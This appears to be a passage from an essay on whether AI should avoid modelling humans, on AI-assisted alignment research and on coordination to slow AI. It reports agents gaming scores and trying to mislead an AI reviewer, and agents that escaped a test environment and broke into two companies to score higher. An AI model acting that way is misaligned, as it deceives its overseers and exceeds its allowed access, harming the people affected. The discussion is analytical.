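Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in simulated audits for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to the use Hubinger had in mind, in which one advanced AI helps align the next.

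A STEM AI could not do most of this work, which requires understanding what counts as flattering a user or betraying a confidence. It might still help with the more abstract parts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents also outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Researchers could study a version of that problem with chess puzzles, which require no knowledge of people. An audience member in 2021 similarly suggested that a system might solve AI safety by reasoning about agents in general. Garrabrant found such reasoning less frightening than human models, but still frightening. Hubinger's objection is therefore too strong if it covers all alignment research, but it holds for the work on deception and sycophancy, where AI has already proved useful.

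That usefulness came with some of the behaviour Kumar and Garrabrant feared. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer, another AI model, by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of the eight ranked in the top three for its fault. The researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

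They had also chosen faults that existing tests can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about tasks without a clear test, such as deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that the next system is safe. They argue that if developers train AI systems to do research using human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The problem Kumar and Garrabrant describe with audits would then affect the research meant to make AI safe.

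The mistakes may also be related, because copies of one model share the same training. A hundred favourable studies by those copies could all depend on one false assumption. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, developers might release a dangerous system before that happens. So a developer who chose STEM AI would give up substantial help with known faults, but would lose less help in judging whether a new system is safe, because AI systems doing that research may produce false confidence.

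### Is coordination nearer than in 2019?

In his reply, Shah guessed that others were pessimistic about strong global coordination. By the summer of 2026, many employees of the leading companies were asking for help with such coordination. On 28 July, employees of these companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

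The blogger Zvi, who supports the statement, describes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request for ways to coordinate in future. It doesn't ask for a slowdown now. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, saying that the world should have the option to slow or pause, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which added to the pressure to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how the agents escaped from a locked test environment and also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

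In the headline's prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would prefer that both cooperate. The dilemma applies to human models too. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B avoids human models | B uses human models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A avoids human models | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A uses human models | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

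Whatever B does, A gains a point by using human models, and the same is true for B. So both use them and get 1 point each, when they would each have got 3 by avoiding them. With a 2-point penalty for using human models, A would do better to avoid them, getting 3 instead of 2 if B also avoids them, and 0 instead of −1 if B uses them.

The penalty works only if inspectors can detect violations. They could count the chips in a data centre, but they have no reliable test for whether a system has learned about people. An agreement to limit computing power would therefore be much easier to enforce than one to avoid human models. Either agreement would also have to include countries that distrust each other. According to The Decoder, Amodei's policy essay of June 2026 presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies. Such an alliance could slow its members but would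 leave its rivals free to continue.

Some proposals would restrict the kind of AI that developers build, as well as how fast they build it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He wants governments to prevent that combination and encourage "tool AI", which can be very powerful but stays under human control. AlphaFold would qualify, but so could a translation system with a detailed human model, because the proposal limits a system's autonomy and not how well it models people. Aguirre's policy could spare science systems from competing with more general ones, but it would not secure the independent audits that Kumar and Garrabrant want.

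Coordination on the speed of AI development looks nearer than it did in 2019, because people who run the leading companies now publicly ask for it, but coordination on avoiding human models looks further away. In 2019, developers could still have hoped to make that choice before they built very capable systems. Companies now sell capable assistants that learned from human text, so they would have to give up a product to join such an agreement.

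### Choosing what AI works on

Shah accepts a more modest version of the idea, which needs neither a global agreement nor a pivotal act. He thinks it is worth steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from tasks such as sales and marketing, because a system's task, in his view, largely determines how much it learns about people. In 2021 he regarded such steering as mostly separate from technical safety research.

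Governments and charities could pay for the measurements that science systems learn from, as laboratories did for decades before AlphaFold. They could also offer prizes for better batteries, or decline to fund research on personalised advertising. One funder's choice could lead to a useful science system sooner, even though it would not stop a company from building a sales system.

Steering AI toward technical tasks has less effect when the same model also does tasks that involve modeling people. An assistant trained on human text can both prove theorems and write advertisements, and training it on more physics problems would not remove its information about customers. The choice of task matters most for systems that developers train from scratch for one purpose, and for further training that could teach a general model how to sell.
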